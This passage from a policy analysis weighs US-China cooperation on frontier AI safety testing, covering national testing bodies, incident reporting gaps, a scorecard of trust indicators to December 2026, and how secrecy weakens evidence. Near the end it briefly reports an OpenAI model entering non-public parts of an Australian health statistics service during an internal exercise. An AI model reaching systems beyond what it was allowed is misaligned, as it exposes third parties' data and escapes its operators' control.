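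Washington can do more in some fields than CAISI's budget suggests. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society describes the department as the only part of the government with an established practice of classified model testing. Beijing can see very little of this work, so it is hard for Beijing to count it as evidence of good faith.

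China has more legal power over its developers but no single body responsible for testing frontier models. Companies that offer generative AI services must pass a security assessment run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Lee and Hedlin report that the regulator recently added requirements on safety testing, tracing models and preventing loss of control. But several ministries share oversight, and many of the most technically experienced people work at private research institutes, which cannot make a company hand over its best model.

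China's counterpart to CAISI at international meetings is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was set up in February 2025 as a network of institutions. The network does not test models itself, but some members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, so American testers would find it awkward to work with.

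Asia Society calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model mostly work in different places from the officials who could act on the result. The next dispute over a test score would probably go to diplomats or trade negotiators, as it would have in Geneva in 2024. Asia Society gives this gap as the main reason the Geneva channel ended after the change of administration.

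Neither government hears about every serious accident from its own companies. No U.S. federal law specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but bills in Congress have stalled, and September's White House accord sets no reporting deadline. Washington could therefore fail to warn Beijing about an accident only because nobody had reported it.

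Chinese developers also disclose unevenly. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with at least one model they released over the past year. That is a poor record for companies whose government wants to help set global rules, but knowing whether American companies do better would require the same count for them. Concordia also found that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60 per cent more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. More researchers would make serious testing easier, whatever Beijing decides to do with them.

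Lee and Hedlin mention in passing that officials from China's internet regulator and state planning commission have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. If they restricted a model because it was dangerous, Chinese companies would lose customers and influence abroad. But Beijing might also restrict a very capable model to keep it out of foreign hands, as Washington has done with some American models. Observers could more easily tell whether safety was the motive if the regulator published its reasons, or if the restriction also covered Chinese state agencies.

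### The record to December 2026

In this table, "not met" means that the event would be public if it had happened, and nothing public shows that it did. "Unknowable" means that the event could have happened in private. Most of the suggested deadlines have not passed, so "not met" does not necessarily mean failure.

| Indicator | Mark | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unflattering results | Unknowable | OpenAI has published bad results about its own models, but neither government is known to have given the other any |
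| A changed release | Not met | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and no developer has cited a finding from the rival country |
| An independent repeat | Not met | Neither government has announced one |
| An early incident report | Unknowable | Nobody has reported an alert through the new channel, but either government could keep one secret |
| Capable testing bodies | Not met | American testers lack money and power, and China has no central testing body |
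| Survival of a quarrel | Met | The September talks took place 12 days after US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models |
| Growing steps | Not met | The governments went from talks to an incident channel and a promise of guardrails, but are not known to have shared anything more sensitive |
| Rules for the state's own models | Not met | The governments have no agreed tests to apply, and their understanding on military AI is unwritten |

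The only indicator the two governments have satisfied is weak evidence, since both also wanted to protect a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to November's chip rules, but the summit went ahead. If, again for illustration, 90 per cent of trustworthy governments and 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones would have kept talking in these conditions, an official's trust would rise from 0.30 to about 0.33. It would be stronger evidence if the truce collapsed and the AI experts still met.

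On 20 November, the day after he had rejected controls at the APEC summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". These could be a larger step, but KJZZ reports that nobody had announced what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Shared limits on real models would count as growth, but if the guardrails are just another name for the talks, the mark should not change.

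Official deadlines would be more useful than suggested ones. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two governments agreed at Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and that Xi called concrete action the key to keeping up the momentum. If the plan included a date for exchanging test results, an observer could check whether the governments met it without guessing what they had intended.

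Thorbecke would use an easier standard. She thinks trust is unrealistic and wants "mutual visibility", in which each side can see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it. More Chinese safety papers and more published test results would count as progress by that standard, even if neither government gave anything up. This visibility might stop each side from assuming the worst about the other's carelessness, but neither would learn from it whether the other would exploit a pause.

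### Display, secrecy and incapacity

A missing indicator is evidence of display only if an honest government would probably have produced it by now, where observers could see it. If Washington and Beijing have not yet shared any findings, December 2026 is too early to expect either to have changed a release because of one.

Secrecy weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a trustworthy government had a 30 per cent chance of giving its rival an early incident report by December 2026, and an untrustworthy one had a 10 per cent chance. An outside analyst who initially put the probability that the government is trustworthy at 0.30, and then heard of no report, should lower it to 0.25 if every such report became public, but only to 0.29 if one in five did. The rival government knows whether it received a report, so it can learn much more from the absence of one than the analyst can.

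Conduct would be evidence of display if an untrustworthy government were more likely to engage in it than a trustworthy one. A government might tell the public that a model had passed a shared test after reporting a worse score to its rival. It might cite the exchange as a reason to reject limits and then release a model that had failed. It might also refuse a request it could easily and safely meet. Neither Washington nor Beijing is publicly known to have done any of these things in a testing exchange.

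The closest evidence in the record is that leaders have repeatedly announced more than anyone has written down, as with the understanding on military AI and Trump's guardrails. Leaders who only wanted credit would do this, but so would leaders who agree on the principle first and leave the details to officials, as is common in diplomacy.

The two governments have moved faster on trade than on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a Board of Trade, which began operating in late September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry published the dates and subjects of the talks, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The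 presidents also agreed in May to start the AI dialogue, but it is unclear whether its November round took place.

The slower progress on AI than on farming could mean that the governments are insincere about AI, which is a reasonable suspicion, but it could also mean that they have not yet decided which agencies should take part. Farming is a much easier subject. Both countries have had agriculture ministries and food inspectors for generations, and an official can count a shipment of soybeans. George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that both sides may want to start with something relatively easy to show results.

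Observers can sometimes tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to cooperate by looking at tasks that need no technical skill. The incident channel still needs named contacts, a definition of an incident and a plan for what follows an alert. Public statements had settled none of these by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Defining an incident will take some care. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The two governments have not said whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would require a call to Beijing.

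Still, two governments that can arrange farm talks should also be able to compile a list of names and telephone numbers. They may have done so privately, since they have good reasons not to publish security officials' contact details. Either government could test the other's readiness by sending a practice alert and timing the reply.
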